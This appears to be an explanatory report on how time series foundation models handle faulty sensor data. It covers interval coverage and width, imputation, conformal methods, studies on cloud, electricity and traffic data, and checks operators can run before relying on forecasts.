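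The width of the intervals therefore doesn't track how unreliable the record is. A single spike makes them two and a half times as wide, even though seven of the eight readings are correct, while a stuck sensor makes them narrower. The network's own response could reduce or increase these effects.

In one of the processes simulated by Ebrahim and colleagues, the series jumps to a new level. The jump inflates the variance that the classical methods estimate, so their 80% intervals become very wide and cover 97 to nearly 100% of outcomes. TimesFM-3's intervals are about half as wide and cover 83 to 89%. Narrower intervals are an advantage here because the jump is real and the series stays at its new level. If a sensor fault had caused the same jump, narrow intervals around the new level would miss the true values.

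### What a higher CRPS leaves open

Meyer and colleagues report only the relative CRPS in the gap experiment, so their results don't show whether the intervals widened enough. For the pipe's ninth hour, when the true temperature is 22 degrees, widening the forecast doubled the CRPS. Moving it up by 3.33 degrees without widening it has the same effect:

| Forecast quantiles (0.1, 0.5, 0.9) | CRPS | Width of 80% interval | Contains 22 degrees |
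|---|---|---|---|
| 19, 21, 24 | 0.67 | 5 | Yes |
| 15, 21, 30 | 1.33 | 15 | Yes |
| 22.33, 24.33, 27.33 | 1.33 | 5 | No |

Reporting both coverage and width would distinguish the second forecast, which is vague but safe, from the third, which is wrong and gives no sign of it. *Foundation models for time series forecasting* (2025) divides each interval's width by the width of a naive model's interval to make series on different scales comparable. In a fault test, it would be better to divide by the tested model's own interval width on the clean context, because the fault can also distort the naive model's interval.

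### The nearest evidence on faulty inputs

The closest measurement comes from solar power forecasting with dataset-trained models. *Predictive Uncertainty in Short-Term PV Forecasting under Missing Data* (2026) compares two ways of filling gaps. Single imputation fills each gap once and treats the estimate as a real reading. Multiple imputation fills it several times with different plausible values and combines the resulting forecasts. With single imputation, a small neural network's 95% intervals covered only 83.0% of outcomes. With five imputations in both training and test data, they covered 93.1%. Accuracy barely changed, so measuring forecast error alone would not have revealed the problem.

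The usual formula for combining $B$ forecasts shows where the extra width comes from:

$$V=\bar V+\left(1+\tfrac1B\right)V_{\text{between}} .$$

Here $\bar V$ is the average variance of the individual forecasts and $V_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between their central values. Suppose the pipe's reading for hour 5 is missing and the seasonal forecast needs it to predict hour 9. If the forecast has a standard deviation of 1.5 degrees when hour 5 is known, and three imputations give 19, 21 and 23 degrees, the combined standard deviation is 2.75 degrees. Filling the gap only once, with 21, would leave it at 1.5 degrees. An operator could use the same procedure with a foundation model by running the model once per imputation, but the procedure's effect on those models' coverage is unknown.

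Prompted language models need a separate test because LLMTime takes its intervals from the spread of its sampled continuations. If a sensor is stuck and every continuation repeats the stuck value, the interval has zero width. Another task provides weak evidence of overconfidence. *CausalDS* (2026) examines 2,231 intervals that twelve models gave for causal quantities, and the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 39% of the time. Those models stated their intervals directly, so this figure can't be applied to LLMTime's forecasts.

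Conformal prediction, which sets an interval's width from the model's past errors, doesn't solve the problem by itself. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) reports that most methods come close to their 90% coverage target on stable processes, but several keep their intervals too narrow when the model acquires a new systematic error. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) reports an extreme example from image classification, in which thresholds set on clean images produced candidate label sets that contained the right label for only 5% of images with severely altered contrast.

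### An illustration with a frozen sensor

The forecasts in this example are invented. The pipe's sensor gets stuck after hour 4, so its eight hourly readings are 20, 24, 30, 26, 26, 26, 26 and 26 degrees. A model that treats the flat stretch as a stable temperature might forecast 26 degrees for each of the next four hours, with an 80% interval from 24.5 to 27.5. The true temperatures for those hours are 22, 25, 31 and 28, so only 25 falls within the interval. A model that treats the flat stretch as missing data might give an interval from 20 to 32, which contains all four temperatures but is too wide for precise planning.

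If the sensor stays frozen, it will record 26 degrees in all four hours. Anyone who checks the narrow interval against those readings will find 100% coverage and may conclude that the intervals are too wide. A method that adjusts intervals to recent coverage would make them even narrower. A constant offset causes a similar problem, because the shifted interval covers the shifted readings as often as before.

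### Newly collected and operational data

Several studies have tested foundation models on unfamiliar data, which is a different problem from faulty data. Unfamiliar readings may be correct, but they come from a process that behaves unlike the series in the model's pretraining data. Repairing a sensor won't help in that case, but fine-tuning or using a different model might.

Toner, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models on Cloud Data*, forecast the volume of requests to Huawei's cloud service, which has strong daily cycles and large spikes. A seasonal naive forecast beat all six foundation models on all four datasets and at all three horizons. On the first dataset, at a horizon of 96 steps, the naive forecast had a MASE of 1.88, compared with 5.75 for TimesFM and 5.62 for the smallest Chronos. In one example, Moirai gave a reasonable forecast,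 a chaotic one five minutes later and a reasonable one five minutes after that.

These results come from early model versions, and the context of 520 five-minute steps covered less than two daily cycles. The data may also contain faults, because Toner and colleagues filled missing values with zeros before the test. They don't report how many values were missing, so we can't tell how much the zeros contributed to the errors.

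In *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?*, Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues (2025) tested models on two years of a home's daily electricity consumption. After fine-tuning on this record, TimesFM had an MAE of 4.49, compared with 4.28 for SAMFormer, a model with fewer than 50,000 parameters trained from scratch. With the same context and horizon, TiRex had an MAE of 3.78 without any training on the home's data. If the tests used the same windows, TiRex was more accurate than both, which complicates the argument for small models. The study covers only one home and includes no naive baseline.

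Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas (2026), in *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models*, also measured interval reliability on recent data. Their interval coverage error is the absolute difference between the share of outcomes outside the 80% interval and the expected 20%. When models forecast vehicle counts at a Romanian junction 1,800 seconds ahead, this error was 0.73 for TimesFM and 0.56 for Moirai 2.0, so about 93% and 76% of outcomes fell outside their intervals. The errors for Chronos-2 and TiRex were below 0.06. However, the record lasts only about two hours, and by the published windowing rule it yields two forecasts per model at this horizon. On Polish electricity data covering 17 months, TiRex's error was between 0.01 and 0.04.

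Results on operational electricity prices are less alarming. Macrocosm, a company that models the US power grid, evaluated day-ahead forecasts of Texas prices over 29 months for the t0 report. The 80% intervals of six foundation models covered between 74% (t0-alpha) and 82% (TimesFM-3) of prices. The t0 models' intervals missed some extreme price spikes.

A further test by Meyer and colleagues suggests how much more accurate a model can look on data from its pretraining set. For electricity demand in Victoria, Australia, t0-alpha's error was 44% of a daily seasonal forecast's in 2014, which is in its pretraining data, and 62% in 2024, which isn't. The two years may differ in other ways. Even on the new data, t0-alpha was clearly more accurate than the seasonal forecast.

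None of these studies injects faults or compares the same context with and without damage. They show that a model can fail on correct readings, so a poor forecast alone doesn't prove that the sensor is broken.

### Checks before relying on a forecast

The most direct check is to replay faults from the operator's own records, as Windmann and colleagues recommend. For each failure in the maintenance log, the operator gives the model the context it would have received at the time and scores the forecast against readings from a second sensor or from after the repair. Hyndman recommends a similar procedure, the rolling-origin backtest, for measuring ordinary accuracy by repeating the forecast from successive past dates. A fault replay has to use the data as they originally arrived, because staff may have later removed the faults from the archive.

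If the log contains few failures, the operator can create more test cases by subtracting a healthy sensor's readings from the faulty sensor's and adding the difference to clean contexts from other dates. The tests should include faults that are still present when the forecast begins, because SensorFault-Bench places faults at random and rarely produces such cases.

Every replay should include a naive baseline that receives the same faulty input. The cloud study shows the need for one, and Chronos-2 failed to beat the last-value forecast on clean pollution and turbine data. An operator should also compare the decisions each forecast leads to. In Macrocosm's trading simulation, repeating an earlier day's price profile gave an error 70% higher than Chronos-2's but earned almost the same profit ($14.1 million against $14.6 million) and a slightly higher return for its risk. Macrocosm chose the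 best trading rule for each model after seeing the results, so small differences in profit mean little.

Operators should leave missing values marked as missing, because single imputation made the solar intervals too narrow and Chronos-2 appears to lose less accuracy with marked gaps than with filled ones. If a model can't accept a mask, multiple imputation is safer than single imputation. The evidence for multiple imputation comes from other kinds of model, so the operator should compare interval coverage under both methods.

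**Coverage needs to be measured separately for each type of fault.** If 10% of forecasts come from faulty inputs, an 80% interval can have 83% coverage on healthy inputs and 53% on faulty ones and still average 80%. Overall coverage can also hide poor intervals in volatile periods, when foundation models make larger errors, according to *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals* (2026). Small samples limit how finely an operator can divide the results. With 100 independent forecasts, a calibrated 80% interval will usually show coverage between 72% and 88%, and overlapping forecasts provide less information.

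If coverage is consistently wrong, the operator can relabel the quantiles, for example by treating the model's 0.05 quantile as the 0.10 quantile if 10% of past outcomes fell below it. In *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models*, relabelling raised the coverage of Chronos-2's 90% intervals on daily Seattle traffic data from 77% to 91%. Across the 14 models, it reduced the pooled calibration error by 37%, but errors that depended on the predicted value largely remained. The same new labels apply to every forecast, so labels fitted on healthy data won't correct for a stuck sensor. Fitting separate labels for each fault could help, but only if software can detect which fault is present.

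The operator should decide in advance when to stop using the model and what to use instead. The trigger should be something in the readings, such as an impossible value, too many missing hours or a flat stretch longer than the process normally produces. The width of the model's interval is a poor trigger because a frozen sensor can make the interval narrower. For the pipe whose sensor froze at 26 degrees after hour 4, a flat forecast has an MAE of 3.0, while repeating the last full cycle before the freeze gives 1.5. That cycle becomes less relevant as the outage continues, so the fallback needs a time limit too. After that, the operator might use another sensor or the long-run average for that hour.
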